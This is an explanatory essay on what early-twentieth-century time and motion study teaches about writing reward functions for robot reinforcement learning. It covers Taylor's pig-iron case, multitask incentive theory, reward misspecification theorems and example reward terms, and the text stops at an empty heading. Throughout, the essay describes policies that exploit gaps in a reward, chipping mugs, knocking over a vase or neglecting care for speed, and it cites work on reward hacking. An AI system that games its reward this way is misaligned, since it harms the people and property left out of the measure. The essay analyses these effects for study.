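# What time and motion study teaches about specifying rewards for physical robot tasks

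## What did time and motion study measure, and what is a robot's reward?

Time and motion study is a set of techniques for measuring manual work and making it more efficient. It developed in the United States between about 1880 and 1920, when engineers began to time factory and building work with stopwatches, and later with film, and employers used the results to set daily targets and pay. Engineers who train robots face a similar problem, because they have to express in numbers what it means to do a physical job well, and speed is one of the easier parts to express. Employers have more than a century of experience with such numbers, including with the harms that the numbers left out.

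Time and motion study combines two different practices. Time study means timing the elements of a job to set how long it should take. Its main promoter was Frederick Winslow Taylor, a Philadelphia engineer who became a management consultant. Motion study means analysing the movements of a job to remove or improve them. It was developed by Frank Gilbreth, a building contractor, and Lillian Gilbreth, his wife and co-author. Lepore (2009) writes in *Screen Time* that Taylor wanted workers to stop loafing, while the Gilbreths wanted to eliminate wasted motion so that workers would tire less. If a bricklayer stoops for every brick, a time study would set a target time that includes the stooping, while a motion study would lead to placing the bricks at waist height so that the bricklayer no longer has to stoop.

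Time study and motion study always overlapped. Taylor treated motion study as another name for his own work, and he changed how workers did a job as well as how fast they did it. At the Bethlehem Steel Company in Pennsylvania, labourers had used the same shovel for heavy ore and light coal. Taylor found that a strong man moved the most material in a day with about 21 pounds on the shovel, so he had the company issue a different shovel for each material. *The Principles of Scientific Management* (Taylor, 1911) reports that the average rose from 16 tons per man per day to 59.

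### How a standard is made

Time study began as an attempt to settle a dispute over how much work a machinist should do in a day. When Taylor became a gang boss at the Midvale Steel Company around 1878, the machinists had agreed among themselves on a pace that he estimated at a third of a good day's work. They held back because the employer would cut the price per piece if they produced more, and they would end up working harder for the same money. Taylor fought them for about three years and roughly doubled the output of many machines, but he told his friends among the men that in their place he would resist too. He concluded that the trouble arose because management didn't know what a proper day's work was, so he set out to measure it.

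Such a measurement produces a standard time, which is the time allowed for one unit of work after adjusting for the worker's pace and adding allowances. The modern textbook procedure starts from a written description of the method and then has four steps.

1. The analyst splits the job into elements, each with a clear start and end.
2. The analyst times every element over several cycles and averages the readings. Their sum is the observed time.
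3. The analyst judges the worker's pace against a normal one and writes the judgement down as a percentage, the pace rating. Someone who seems 10 per cent faster than normal gets 110 per cent, which lengthens the time, since an ordinary worker would need longer.
4. The analyst adds an allowance, which is time for rest, personal needs and unavoidable delay.

In one line:

standard time = observed time × pace rating × (1 + allowance)

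In an invented packing job, a worker packs four mugs to a carton. Folding the carton takes 6 seconds on average, placing the mugs 18, stuffing paper around them 5, and taping the carton and pushing it away 7. The observed time is 36 seconds. The analyst thinks the worker is going 10 per cent faster than normal, so the time becomes 36 × 1.10 = 39.6 seconds. An allowance of 15 per cent for rest and delays brings it to 45.5 seconds, or 79 cartons an hour. Over an eight-hour shift, the target is about 632 cartons, and the allowance adds up to a little over an hour.

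The stopwatch measures only the 36 seconds. A second analyst might record the same time, judge the pace normal and allow 10 per cent. The standard would then be 39.6 seconds, or 91 cartons an hour. The twelve extra cartons come entirely from the difference in judgement. Such judgements were already contested in Taylor's lifetime. Snow's *How Middle Management Made the Modern World* recounts a 1914 hearing of the federal Commission on Industrial Relations at which the commission's lawyer, William O. Thompson, asked who made the final decision when a worker disputed a time. Taylor answered that a "code of laws" decided it. Thompson replied that a code of laws is inanimate and cannot decide anything.

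The employer then ties pay to the standard. A piece rate is a fixed sum per unit produced. Taylor also paid bonuses of 30 to 100 per cent of ordinary wages to workers who finished the task in the prescribed way and within the set time.

### The pig-iron case

Taylor's best-known example is the loading of pig iron, crude iron cast in bars of about 92 pounds, at Bethlehem. Taylor says about 75 men carried these bars up a plank into railway cars, averaging 12.5 long tons per man per day (a long ton is 2,240 pounds). From his own study, he concluded that a first-class man should load 47 to 48 tons. He offered a labourer he calls Schmidt $1.85 a day instead of $1.15, and had a man with a watch tell him when to lift, walk and sit down. By half past five Schmidt had loaded 47.5 tons, and according to Taylor he practically never fell short in the next three years. Output rose to 3.8 times its earlier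 level and pay to 1.6 times, so the wage cost of a ton fell from about 9 cents to 3.9.

Taylor wrote rest into the task, so the common criticism that he ignored fatigue is wrong in its simple form. He had paid two strong labourers double wages to work at their best while a young college graduate timed their movements. He wanted to know how much work a man could do each day for years and still thrive, not how much he could do in a short spurt. He first tried measuring the work in foot-pounds, the engineer's unit for force multiplied by distance, but foot-pounds did not track how tired the men became. One job could wear a man out at an eighth of a horsepower, while another left him no more tired at half a horsepower. Foot-pounds were a poor proxy (a measured quantity that stands in for what the designer wants), because a man who stands still with a 92-pound bar in his hands does no mechanical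 work, yet he tires about as fast as if he were walking with it.

Carl Barth, the mathematician among Taylor's colleagues, re-examined the data and found that the share of the day a man spends under load fitted them better. The limit was 43 per cent of the day with a 92-pound bar and 58 per cent with a 46-pound half-bar.

Taylor counted the walk back from the car as time free from load. In a footnote for sceptics he uses 42 per cent in place of 43 for the time under load, which is 252 minutes of a 600-minute day. A man moves 1,156 bars in that time, which leaves 0.22 minutes for each. The average distance to the car is 36 feet, and at Taylor's walking speed of 0.006 minutes per foot the loaded walk alone uses up nearly all of that. The walk back takes another 250 minutes or so a day. That leaves roughly 98 minutes for sitting down and everything else, perhaps more in practice, since many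 of the men ran on the plank. The 58 per cent free from load rested a man's arms, but he spent much of it walking, and he covered about sixteen miles a day in all.

Taylor says that only about one man in eight in the gang was physically able to keep up the pace, and that most of the others got different jobs with the company.

Historians who went back to the records found a messier story. Snow describes how, on 13 March 1899, two of Taylor's assistants, James Gillespie and Hartley Wolle, had ten men, whom they thought were fast workers, load iron as quickly as they could. Scaled up to a full day, the rate came to over 75 tons per man. The assistants knew that nobody could sustain this, so they took off 40 per cent for rest, which gives about 45 tons. In the terms of the formula, they started from 8 minutes a ton and added an allowance of 67 per cent. Snow calls the cut arbitrary and asks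 why it was not 55 or 60 per cent, which would have produced tasks of about 34 or 30 tons. On this account, the 45-ton task came from a short burst by fast men and a round-figure deduction, not from a law of fatigue.

Taylor's claim of harmony was as unfounded as his claim of science. He wrote that it was his duty to reach the new rate without any quarrel with the men, but the men his assistants had timed refused to work by the piece. The assistants came back with orders to fire anyone who would not accept. Of seven replacements who agreed to start on 30 March, five turned up, and three came the next day. Only Henry Noll, the real Schmidt, lasted, and a contemporary account said he "at times constituted our whole piecework gang." The refusals are easy to understand, because at Taylor's price of 3.9 cents a ton a man had to load more than 29 tons a day, over twice the old average, to earn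 his old wage.

Snow is openly hostile to Taylor, which may bias some of the commentary. But Snow gives specific dates and names, and *Frederick W. Taylor's 1899 pig iron observations* (Wrege and Hodgetts, 2000), which relies almost exclusively on primary sources, also concludes that the famous anecdote is erroneous. So the 47.5 tons seems best treated as a target that a few hand-picked men may have met, and Taylor's version as a statement of what he thought a well-designed task looked like.

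Taylor told a congressional committee in 1912 that no task should overwork a man in any way, as Invention & Technology's *Automating The Worker* reports. When he cut the working day of women who inspected steel bicycle balls from 10.5 hours to 8.5 in steps, output rose at every step. He later gave them four ten-minute breaks a day because they grew nervous after about an hour and a half of continuous work. His method was good at finding this kind of fatigue, which showed up in production. His evidence that the pig-iron task did no harm was that the men kept up the pace and drew the higher pay. That test would have missed damage that builds up for years before it slows anyone down. Snow reports that the Commission on Industrial Relations found "no reasonable basis" for a variety of claims about scientific management's respect for workers' health.

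### Gilbreth's bricks

Frank Gilbreth's bricklaying shows how much a change of method can raise output. He designed a scaffold that rose with the wall, so the bricklayer no longer had to lower and raise his whole body to pick up each brick, which weighed about five pounds. Labourers sorted the bricks in advance and stacked them with the best edge up. Mortar of the right consistency let the bricklayer press a brick into place by hand without tapping it, and a deep mortar box close to the bricks let him fill his trowel with one hand while he took a brick with the other. Taylor, who retold the case with admiration, reports that motions per brick fell from eighteen to five, and that output rose from 120 bricks per man per hour to 350 on a twelve-inch factory wall.

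If those figures are right, the men were not moving faster. At 120 bricks an hour, a bricklayer spends 30 seconds on each brick, or 1.7 seconds per motion. At 350, he spends about 10 seconds, or 2.1 seconds per motion. The comparison is rough because motions differ in size, but it supports the Gilbreths' claim that the gain came from the method, not the pace. It doesn't account for the extra lifting, since each man no longer stooped but now lifted nearly three times as many bricks an hour.

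The figures also need care because they are Gilbreth's own and come from selected men who had mastered the method. He dropped those who failed to learn it. The 350 is a count per bricklayer that leaves out the labourers who sorted the bricks and adjusted the scaffold, so the gain per person on the site must have been smaller, though the figures do not show by how much. In *Motion Study* (1911), Gilbreth made this division of labour an explicit principle: bricklayers should keep the motions that need skill, and specially trained labourers should take those that need only strength, endurance and speed.

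Price (1989), in *Frank and Lillian Gilbreth and the Manufacture and Marketing of Motion Study*, describes the same thing happening indoors, in Gilbreth's work at the New England Butt Company, which made braiding machines. Gilbreth announced that output per assembler had risen from 11 or 12 machines a day to 60. He credited micro-motion study, his new technique of filming workers beside a clock that showed thousandths of a minute or less. But Price found that Gilbreth had settled the most important changes by plain observation before the film laboratory was finished, and that the large gain per assembler came from giving the slow parts of the job to other workers. Gilbreth still relied almost entirely on the stopwatch to set piece rates, because the factory was too dark to film in.

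Price concludes overall that the Gilbreths' methods were sound in theory but brought only partial and temporary gains in practice, and often made relations with workers worse. Masons went on strike twice at Gilbreth's building sites. His analytical tools have held up better than the claims he made to sell them. By 1915 he had reduced all manual work to sixteen basic motions, which he called therbligs, roughly his own name backwards, and charted them against time for each part of the body. They include "grasp" and "transport loaded", and also "rest", so his description of a job included recovery.

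### What a robot's reward is

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. It produces a policy, the learned rule a robot uses to choose its next action from what it senses. A robot arm that packs mugs, for example, might use camera images and its joint angles to choose a small movement of each joint many times a second. After each action, the training software computes a number, the reward, from a formula the designers wrote. An episode is one complete attempt at the task, such as going from an empty carton to a sealed one.

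Training consists of a very large number of episodes, often in simulation. The software adjusts the policy so that actions which led to high totals become more likely. The total for an episode, the return, is usually written

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a number at or slightly below 1, which makes later rewards count for a little less. The reward is thus the number that training makes as large as possible over time. The policy has no other source of information about what the designers wanted. (Many robots learn by imitating human demonstrations, without a reward, and engineers then tune them for speed; the issue of what to measure is much the same.)

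Suppose the designers give the arm 1 point for every sealed carton, and training finds two ways of packing. One takes 40 seconds and sets each mug down gently. The other takes 36 seconds because the gripper lets go slightly too early, which chips one mug in fifty. The slower policy earns 90 points an hour and the faster one earns 100, so training favours the faster one. The designers used sealed cartons as a proxy for customers receiving four whole mugs. The chipped mugs are a side effect, which is a consequence of doing the task that matters to someone but isn't counted in the reward.

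The designers can respond in two obvious ways. One is to add a penalty, a negative reward term that subtracts points for an unwanted quantity. The hasty policy handles 400 mugs an hour and chips 8, so with a penalty of 1 point per chipped mug it still scores higher, by 92 to 90. With a penalty of 2 points it scores lower, by 84 to 90. The other is to impose a constraint, a limit the policy must not exceed however much reward it would gain, such as a maximum height at which the gripper may open. To use a penalty, the designers have to choose the right size for it and have some way of detecting chips. They can only set the constraint if someone has worked out that the release height was the problem. Real robot rewards contain many more terms, but they are built from the same parts.

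### How far the two match

| In the factory | In the robot | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard time | Target cycle time, measured from the start of one unit to the start of the next | A standard time contains an allowance; a target cycle time need not |
| Piece rate | Reward per unit | A worker can refuse the rate or quit |
| Allowance | Penalty or constraint | An allowance adds time in advance; a penalty charges for a measured harm, and a constraint rules an action out |

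The third row is the loosest, and the pig-iron story helps show why. Taylor thought that if Schmidt had attacked the pile alone, eager for his high wages, he would have been exhausted by eleven or twelve o'clock. Taylor expected a man paid by output to skip the rest that his output depended on. Fining Schmidt for skipping a rest would have been a penalty. Taylor instead had a man with a watch tell him when to rest, which is closer to a constraint. In the packing example, the 15 per cent allowance only makes time available, and nothing in the formula prevents a worker on piece rates from skipping the break to pack more cartons.

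The table has no row for motion study because its counterpart in robotics is mostly outside the reward. For example, an engineer who moves the mugs closer to the robot arm, or fits a gripper that picks up two at once, shortens the cycle without making the arm move faster.

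## Why does rewarding one measure harm what is not measured?

The packing arm chipped mugs because gentle placement takes time and the reward counted only sealed cartons. A worker on piece rates can become careless for the same reason. This harm occurs only when the reward omits something that takes time or effort away from the rewarded task. If gentle placement took no extra time, the arm would gain nothing by placing mugs roughly.

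Suppose a robot splits one unit of capacity, such as the seconds in a cycle, between speed v and care c, so that v + c = 1. The true value of its work is √v + √c. The square roots represent diminishing returns, since the first bit of care prevents more damage than the last. An even split gives √0.5 + √0.5 = 1.41, the highest possible value. If the designer rewards √v alone, the reward is highest at v = 1 and c = 0, where the true value is only 1. As the robot moves from the even split to that point, the designer sees the reward rise from 0.71 to 1 while the true value falls by 29 per cent.

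### A worker with two tasks

Economists first studied this problem in human workers. Standard theory implied that an employer who can measure output should tie pay to it, yet many employers with good measures pay a fixed wage. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains that they do so because most jobs have several parts. If an employer can count pieces but can't judge their quality, a piece rate may lead workers to raise volume at the expense of quality. If inspectors protect quality, workers may neglect or abuse the machines instead.

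In the simplest version of the model, a worker chooses how much effort to put into two tasks, and the employer can measure only one of them. Holmstrom and Milgrom use a teacher, whose pupils' basic skills show up in test scores while their higher-order thinking does not. Speed and care fit just as well. Call the efforts t₁ for speed and t₂ for care. Together they cost the worker C(t₁, t₂), which is the strain of the work expressed in money. The employer pays

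wage = β + α × (t₁ + noise)

where β is a fixed sum and α is the strength of the incentive, the extra pay for one more unit of measured output. The worker adds effort to each task until one more unit costs as much as it earns:

C₁ = α and C₂ = 0

Here C₁ is the cost of one more unit of speed, and C₂ is the cost of one more unit of care. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people don't mind working up to a point, so when C₂ is zero the worker still takes care without being paid for it, until more of it would become a burden.

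Now the employer raises α and the worker speeds up. Let C₁₂ be the amount by which an extra unit of speed raises C₂, and C₂₂ the amount by which an extra unit of care raises it. If C₁₂ is positive, the tasks compete, because a worker in a hurry finds each bit of care harder to fit in. For C₂ to stay at zero, the two effects have to cancel:

C₁₂ × (change in speed) + C₂₂ × (change in care) = 0

Each extra unit of speed therefore reduces care by C₁₂/C₂₂ units. This does not require the worker to be dishonest or lazy, and the worker may well be working harder than before.

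An employer who understands this will set α lower. If a unit of speed is worth B₁ to the employer and a unit of care B₂, the best incentive is

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

The numerator is the value of a unit of speed minus the value of the care it displaces. The denominator accounts for risk, where r is the worker's dislike of uncertain pay, σ² is the noise in the measurement, and C₁₁ is how quickly the cost of each extra unit of speed rises as speed increases. The incentive weakens as the noise increases.

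Suppose an employer can measure speed without noise, each extra unit of speed reduces care by half a unit, and a unit of speed is worth $1. The best rate to pay per extra unit of speed is $1 if care is worth nothing, 50 cents if a unit of care is worth $1, and zero if it is worth $2. If a unit of care is worth $3, the best rate is minus 50 cents, so the employer would want to charge the worker for speed. But a worker who can freely hold back output would do so, which means the lowest practical rate is zero. When a unit of care is worth $2 or more, the employer should therefore pay nothing extra for speed, even though speed is valuable and perfectly measured.

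Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a worker who divides attention between a measured and an unmeasured task, and who minds only the total, not how it is divided. Because attention earns money only on the measured task, any positive rate moves all of it there. They prove that if the job is worthless without some of the unmeasured task, a fixed wage is best, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. They use this to explain why home-remodelling contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. Homeowners can't easily measure courtesy or attention to detail. Commercial builders do sign such clauses, because their buyers can specify and check quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom concede another plausible explanation, which is that homeowners often change the design halfway through, and this would void the deadline.

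Besides tying pay only weakly to speed, employers can forbid activities that compete for a worker's attention. On this account, rigid workplace rules are a sensible response where output is hard to measure. Employers can also give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another.

The fixed wage works only if the worker does useful things without a bonus. Reinforcement learning from scratch has no equivalent, because a policy with no reward has nothing to learn from. Halving the whole reward doesn't change which policy is optimal. For a robot, a "weaker incentive" has to mean a smaller speed term relative to the other terms.

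### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, made this link between pay and robot rewards explicit. A complete contract would state what the worker receives for every action in every circumstance. Real contracts are incomplete because people can't foresee everything, drafting costs money, and courts can't verify some of the things that matter. Reward designers face similar limits. They overlook things, run out of engineering time, and don't know how to express some of what they want in a form that a program can learn from. Sometimes people leave gaps deliberately because they plan to renegotiate the contract or revise the reward once they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

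The multitask model applies directly to robots. A designer may think of fetching coffee as one task, but not hurting anyone in the break room is a second task. In a self-driving car, speed is easy to reward, while making room for other drivers is hard to reward reliably. The designer may have to reward speed less than would otherwise be ideal so that the less reliable reward for cooperation has some effect.

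A robot also lacks the implied terms that law and custom add to a worker's contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss an example in which a robot is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase later appears in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward covers only boxes. A person hired on the same terms would walk around the vase, even though the contract doesn't mention vases, because a worker who broke it might have to pay for it, lose the job or feel ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will need robots that can draw on such outside norms, but they don't show how to build one. A later paper, *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), describes their work as mostly a conceptual framework, which seems fair because it explains why rewards have gaps but not how much damage a gap does.

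### The theorem on omitted attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, tackled that question with a mathematical model. They describe the world by a list of attributes that a person cares about, such as cartons packed, mugs intact and wear on the arm (scored so that more is better). The reward covers only some of them. The main assumptions are these:

- The person is better off with more of any attribute, other things being equal.
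- One shared constraint limits all the attributes together, so raising any of them uses up some of what is available.
- Each attribute has a minimum below which it cannot fall.
- The reward rises with every attribute it includes and ignores at least one other.
- The optimiser keeps going until the reward is as high as the constraint allows.

Under these assumptions, if the process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. Suppose the process has settled and an omitted attribute is still above its minimum. The optimiser could lower that attribute slightly and use the shared resource this frees to raise a rewarded attribute. The reward would go up, so it can't have been at its highest. In the speed-and-care example, any c above zero could still be converted into v.

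Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this theorem alone does not prove any harm. If the true value were 10v + c, putting everything into speed would be right. They add a second theorem for the harmful case. It requires, roughly, that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, which tends to hold when each attribute has diminishing returns. It also requires that an omitted attribute can fall very low. Then, for any given level of welfare, optimisation ends below it if that attribute's minimum is low enough. In the speed-and-care example, care can't fall below zero, so the loss stops at 0.41. The most a packing arm can do to a mug is break it, but the loss could be much greater if a person is standing next to the arm, because it could injure them.

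Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the result with a system that recommends online content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. They tried every pair of these as the reward, and in each case the total value eventually fell below its starting level.

A reward can fail even if it includes every attribute. The philosopher Sven Neth objected that the theorem covers only rewards that leave attributes out, when a reward could include them all and still be too simple. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports this objection and studies rewards that include every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates. In its example, an AI system runs a restaurant and has accurate data on both meals served and customer satisfaction. Some rewards that rise with both are still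 highest when the system buys the cheapest ingredients and sacrifices satisfaction completely.

How much a wrong weight matters depends on the form of the reward. If the designer rewards √v + 0.5√c, giving care half its proper weight, the policy that maximises this reward puts 0.8 into speed and 0.2 into care. The true value is 1.34, only 5 per cent below the best possible. But if the designer rewards v + 0.9c, a much smaller error in the weight, care drops to zero because capacity always earns more reward when it goes into speed, and the true value is 1 again. The penalty of 1 point per chipped mug in the packing example was also a wrong weight.

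Cross and colleagues prove only that such bad rewards exist, and they say they can't tell how likely a designer is to choose one. Including every attribute in the reward also has some benefit, because the optimiser will at least not make one attribute worse without improving another.

### When the harm does not follow

A robot can learn to be careful without a separate reward for care if care helps the measured task. A careful grasp takes longer but avoids a second attempt, so rewarding throughput (units completed per hour, counting the time spent on failed attempts) also rewards care. In the multitask model, C₁₂ is negative in this case, and the best incentive for speed is stronger than it would otherwise be.

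This help has to be fairly large before the best policy gives any capacity to care. Suppose the reward is √v multiplied by the share of grasps that succeed, and that share rises in a straight line from s with no care to 100 per cent with full care. If s is 50 per cent, the best policy gives a third of its capacity to care. If s is 80 per cent, it gives none, because it is quicker to fail one time in five and try again. In this example, the best policy includes some care only if careless grasps fail more than one time in three. The exact threshold depends on the square root, but a threshold of this kind is likely wherever retries are quick.

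Wang and Huang (2026) adapt the multitask model to AI systems in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* and reach a similar view. Their main proof assumes that each kind of quality depends only on the effort spent on it, so effort on one quality can't improve another. They argue that without this assumption, unmeasured qualities can "free-ride" on measured ones, which reduces the neglect. Some neglect remains as long as some unmeasured quality is imperfectly correlated with everything the designer measures.

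Their model also allows for an agent that responds only partly to the score. If the speed score and the true value each account for half of the robot's behaviour, the weights are 1 for speed and 0.5 for care, and the true value is again 1.34. A policy that learned from careful human demonstrations before engineers tuned it for speed might behave this way, at least until further tuning erases what it learned from them.

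Stopping early can also prevent the harm. There is often waste at the start of training, and it can be removed without harm. Suppose the robot starts with speed v = 0.2 and care c = 0.5, and wastes the remaining 0.3 on unnecessary movement. The true value is 1.15. As training turns the waste into speed, the true value rises to 1.41 at v = 0.5. After that, the robot can gain speed only by taking less care, and the true value falls to 1.26 at v = 0.9 and to 1 at the end of training. The reward rises throughout, so it can't be used to tell when to stop.

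Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this rise and fall occurs. They trained policies in small simulated worlds, such as grids that a program has to cross, on rewards that differed from the true one by varying amounts. The true reward fell after a peak in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. That figure should not be applied to robots, because the rewards were random blends, not rewards written by a designer who forgot to include care. Karwowski and colleagues also devised a rule for stopping training that provably avoids the fall if the designer can say how far the reward might be from the true one. The rule prevented the fall in every experiment, but it stopped training so early that it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

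Early stopping helps only if the true reward rises before it falls. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two flawed rewards in a toy model with a handful of possible outputs. When the flaw favours bad outputs that are rare at first, the true reward climbs from 0.31 to about 0.67 before falling to 0.40. The true reward falls from the start if the flaw favours a bad output that is already common. A robot that already works without waste is in a position similar to this second case, because it can only go faster by taking less care.

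Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two other solutions. If the robot can hold every omitted attribute where it is, any gain in reward is also a gain in true value. With c fixed at 0.5, for instance, speed stops at 0.5 and the true value stays at 1.41. They admit that this is hard to do when the omitted attributes are numerous and unknown. Alternatively, a person can keep revising the reward so that it always covers the attributes that matter most at that moment. This guarantees improvement if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up.

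### Which conditions a robot task meets

The reward for a physical task almost always leaves something out, for the reasons Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list. What it rewards and what it leaves out usually share a limit as well. Slowing down before contact leaves less time for the next mug, and the arm's motors can supply only so much torque. The exception is a task with waste still in it. Fixing a badly laid-out robot cell may bring the kind of gain Gilbreth found in bricklaying, but speed and care compete once the waste is gone.

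Whether care helps the measured task depends largely on when the effects of carelessness appear. Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues (2022), in *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems*, point out that a system will push harms outside whatever time horizon its designers choose. If an episode ends when the carton is sealed, dropping a mug wastes time within the episode, so training will tend to prevent drops. A hairline crack that the customer finds a week later does not lower the arm's reward, and neither does a gearbox that wears out in a year instead of five.

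Early stopping is the least dependable protection. Engineers can stop training at any time, but to know when to stop they need a separate measure of the damage. If that measure were easy to get, they would probably have included it in the reward. So a typical robot task is fairly safe from carelessness that interrupts the work, but exposed to carelessness whose harm shows up later or affects someone else.

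## How is speed written into a robot's reward today?

Robotics papers usually list the reward's terms and weights in a table, and the reward at each step is the weighted sum of those terms. The tables show which kinds of care the designers included in the reward. They also include speed, but some of the strongest pressure for speed comes from parts of the training setup that the tables don't list.

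### A reward for walking

One of the shortest recent examples comes from *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* (2026), which trains the legs of a humanoid robot with four terms:

reward = 1.2 × speed match + 1.1 × turning match − 0.000004 × squared torques − 0.6 × squared wobble

The speed match is exp(−error²/σ), where the error is the gap between the commanded and actual velocity, and σ sets how much error the designers tolerate. It equals 1 when the robot moves exactly as commanded and shrinks towards 0 as the error grows. The turning match works the same way. Torque is the turning force at a joint, and wobble is how fast the body rolls and pitches.

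If the command is 1 metre per second, the robot loses as much reward by walking at 1.3 as at 0.7, so this reward doesn't push it to go as fast as it can. As with Taylor's daily task, the pressure to go faster depends on the target someone sets.

The weights determine how much effort the robot will use to reach that target. Suppose each of twelve leg joints exerts 50 newton-metres. The squared torques add up to 30,000 and the penalty is 0.12 points, a tenth of the reward for a perfect speed match. At 100 newton-metres the penalty is 0.48 points, but using that much torque still increases the total reward if the robot would otherwise fall far short of its target speed.

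Most walking rewards are longer. *Towards Miniature Humanoid Tele-Loco-Manipulation Using Virtual Reality and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists four rewards and twelve penalties. The penalties apply to abrupt changes of action, fast or sharply accelerating joints, feet that slide while on the ground, and joints that reach the end of their range. There is also a penalty of 10 for contact with the arms, body or head. Many rewards also penalize energy use. The energy penalty in *Learning Versatile Humanoid Manipulation with Touch Dreaming* (2026) applies to large motor effort at each instant.

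Designers add many of these penalties to protect the robot. In *Humanoid Parkour Learning*, Zhuang, Yao and Zhao (2024) group penalties for unnecessary arm and waist movements, feet that come too close together, and rapid changes of action under safety. They wanted smooth actions partly because parkour pushes the motors to their limits and can damage the hardware. In *CLOT* (2026), a system that makes a humanoid copy an operator's movements, the listed tracking rewards have weights between 0.5 and 1.5, while a collision has a weight of −30 and ending an episode early has a weight of −200.

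Collision terms are often a crude way to protect people. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) trains a four-legged robot to walk on two legs. At each step, its collision term counts how many of the robot's thighs, calves, hips and trunk have a contact force above a very low threshold, and subtracts 2 points for each. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control for an Inline Skating Humanoid Robot* (2026) also counts contacts above a threshold. These counts don't measure how hard each contact is, so a light brush that lasts 50 steps draws 50 times the penalty of a violent knock that lasts one.

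### A reward for handling objects

An untrained arm almost never picks anything up by chance, so a reward for success alone gives it little to learn from. Designers therefore reward each stage leading up to success. To train an arm to lift a cube, *FOCUS* (2026) gives a weight of 10 to moving the gripper close, 8 to closing it at the right place, 15 to having the cube more than 4 centimetres up, and 16 to bringing it near a goal position. None of these terms includes time, but the arm receives these rewards at every step, so in an episode of fixed length its total is higher if it reaches the goal sooner.

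*GOTT* (2026), which trains robot hands to grasp, shows how detailed these terms can be. The hand earns a point when its thumb touches the object and another when a finger touches it at the same time. A touch counts once the force exceeds 0.05 newtons, about the weight of a five-gram coin, and a crushing grip earns no less than a gentle one. The hand also earns points for the object's height, but only while grasping it, and the designers capped this term so that throwing the object upwards earns nothing extra. Other terms discourage the hand from sliding or turning the object while grasping it.

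Some handling rewards also penalize collisions. *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation* (2026) gives staying clear of the floor a weight of 0.25 and lifting the block a weight of 2. In *HANDFUL* (2026), the penalty includes the total force that the hand and the block it holds exert on the table.

| Term | What the program measures | What it leaves out |
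|---|---|---|
| Task | Velocity, or the position of the object | Hidden damage to the object; anything after the episode |
| Time penalty or speed target | Steps used, or the gap from a commanded speed | Whether that speed suits the surroundings |
| Energy and torque | Motor effort at this instant | Gear wear that builds up over months |
| Change of action | The difference between two successive commands | Shocks that come from an impact |
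| Collision | Contact with listed parts, sometimes with its force | Who or what the robot hit, and the injury |

All these terms describe the robot, the object or the ground, usually with values taken from a simulator. If the simulation contains no people, the robot can't learn from it how to behave around them, however large the collision penalty. Safety standards set limits on the force a robot may exert on a person, but none of the collision terms above refers to such a limit.

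### Paying for speed directly

Robots that learn from human demonstrations are often much slower than people. *SpeedTuning* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from ALOHA, a widely used two-armed robot operated remotely to record demonstrations. The operator needs over 15 seconds to cut some tape and stick it to a box, and over 22 seconds to fit a velcro shoe onto a foot. A person can do either job by hand in under 5 seconds. A policy that imitates the recordings copies their slow pace, which is a problem in a factory, where speed directly affects output.

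Yuan and colleagues leave the imitating policy as it is and train a second policy that decides how fast to play its movements. At each step the second policy earns

α × v² + task success

where v is the chosen multiple of the original speed and α is the weight on speed. The square has a purpose. If the episode ends when the task does, a robot at double speed collects the speed reward for half as many steps. With plain v, those two effects would cancel, and the robot would earn the same total at any pace. With v² the total grows with speed. In their simulated tests, an exponent of 2 gave the best combination of speed and success.

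The robots ran more than 2.4 times as fast as the original policy on all six tasks. The second policy also learned where to slow down. While pouring almonds, it quickly opened the lid and picked up the can, slowed for the pour, and then sped up again. Slowing down there helps because the policy loses the success reward if it spills.

*π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) uses a time penalty instead. Physical Intelligence's robot loses 1 point at every step until it finishes, and a large extra sum if it fails. Its arms receive 50 commands a second, so it loses 50 points a second if each command is a step. The size of the failure penalty determines how much extra risk of failure is acceptable to save a second. If the penalty were 10,000 points, saving 4 seconds per attempt would save 200 points, enough to offset 2 more failures per 100 attempts.

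Training optimises this total indirectly. A separate network predicts how many steps remain until success, and the policy learns to favour actions that turn out better than predicted. On some of the hardest tasks, this method more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate. In terms of the multitask model, both could improve because these robots still had waste to remove.

People judge whether each attempt succeeded, so the reward partly reflects quality. An espresso attempt fails if the robot spills the coffee, and in one laundry test a shirt fails if its collar faces down. But the success criteria also include deadlines, so a perfect espresso that takes more than 200 seconds counts as a failure. The reward doesn't penalize gripping the machine too hard unless this causes something the judges can see.

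Measures used to compare finished policies also combine speed and success. *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (2026) uses one that adds 1 divided by the completion time for each success and subtracts 1 divided by the time limit for each failure. The limit for stacking cups is 10 seconds, so a robot that takes 4 seconds and fails one time in seven gets the same average score as a robot that takes 5 seconds and never fails. That may be reasonable for plastic cups, but the formula would be the same for glass cups, which can break when the robot fails.

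### The discount factor

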